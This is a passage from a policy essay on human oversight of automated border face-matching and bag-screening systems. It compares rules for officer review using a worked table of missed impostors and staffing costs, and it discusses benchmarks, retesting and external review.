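A common reply is that correcting the machine is only one reason to involve a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list others, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the people affected with dignity and taking responsibility. They argue that lawmakers should say which of these roles they want the person to fill, because each needs different skills and working conditions.

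Officers can gather context that the algorithm lacks, such as whether the camera has photographed the wrong person, but a rule that makes them confirm every match gives them no time to do so. If officers are there to provide context, they should be free to watch and talk to travellers instead of repeating the machine's comparison.

Travellers can also appeal to an officer. A genuine traveller whom the machine rejects needs help within minutes, and a written complaint after the flight has left is a poor substitute. This is a strong argument for having staff near every gate, even if they don't improve accuracy. But appeals help only people the machine has flagged. If an impostor gets through with a stolen passport, its owner can't appeal because they don't know it happened.

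Responsibility is the least convincing of these replies when officers have only seconds to decide. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people with little control over an automated system can be blamed for its failures. An officer who accepts a false match between two very similar faces has done what nearly anyone would do, and the managers who chose the threshold and the staffing level had more influence over the outcome. The detective in the Osorio case, by contrast, had time to look for other evidence and chose whether to ask for a warrant, so it makes sense to hold him responsible for checking the match.

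### Three duties compared

A rule could require a human in every decision, a human for alarms only, or proof that the human and the machine perform well together. The first option, unlike the second, requires an officer to check people and bags that the machine has cleared.

For faces, the value of that extra check depends almost entirely on how many impostors the machine misses. Suppose again that ten impostors come among a million travellers and that officers stop 86% of those the machine flags. Suppose also that an officer who looks for six seconds notices half of the machine's false matches, about the rate at which Fysh and Bindemann's students noticed wrong labels.

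| | Machine flags 99% of impostors | Machine flags 50% of impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors who get through if officers check alarms only | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Impostors who get through if officers check everyone | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Extra officer hours per additional impostor stopped | about 33,000 | about 660 |

If the machine flags 99% of impostors, requiring a human in every decision would take many hours and stop almost no additional impostors. Officers would do more good by spending those hours examining flagged travellers properly. If impostors choose documents well enough to fool the machine half the time, the extra check may be worthwhile. It would also delay some genuine travellers. If officers doubted 1% of correct matches, they would carry out about 10,000 needless checks per million travellers.

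The case for involving a human in every decision is stronger for bag screening, unless the software misses very few threats of any kind, including new ones.

A lawmaker without test results can't tell which of these situations applies. The main advantage of requiring proof is that the agency would have to run covert tests that include lookalikes and items the machine tends to miss. It could then use the results to decide where to put its officers.

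A proof requirement needs a benchmark, and the choice can decide whether a team of officer and machine passes. In the face-matching experiments with an accurate machine, nearly every team would pass if it only had to beat an officer working alone, but nearly all would fail if they had to beat the machine alone. Requiring teams to beat the machine is too strict where officers are there to help travellers or use context, but if a team does much worse than the machine, having officers repeat the comparison is making the results worse. The test should also report missed impostors and delayed travellers separately, since a good average can hide a bad result on either.

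A good test result can go out of date when the supplier changes the software, and it does not help a traveller whom the system gets wrong. A proof requirement would therefore have to include repeat tests after major updates and a quick human review for anyone the machine flags.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because Green's proposal depends on public approval but publishing the results could help attackers. An outside body with security clearance could judge the results instead, as the Inspector General does in covert tests, but it would need the power to stop a system that fails. M-25-21 gives nobody outside the agency a comparable role. Its independent reviewer works for the agency, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive the testing.
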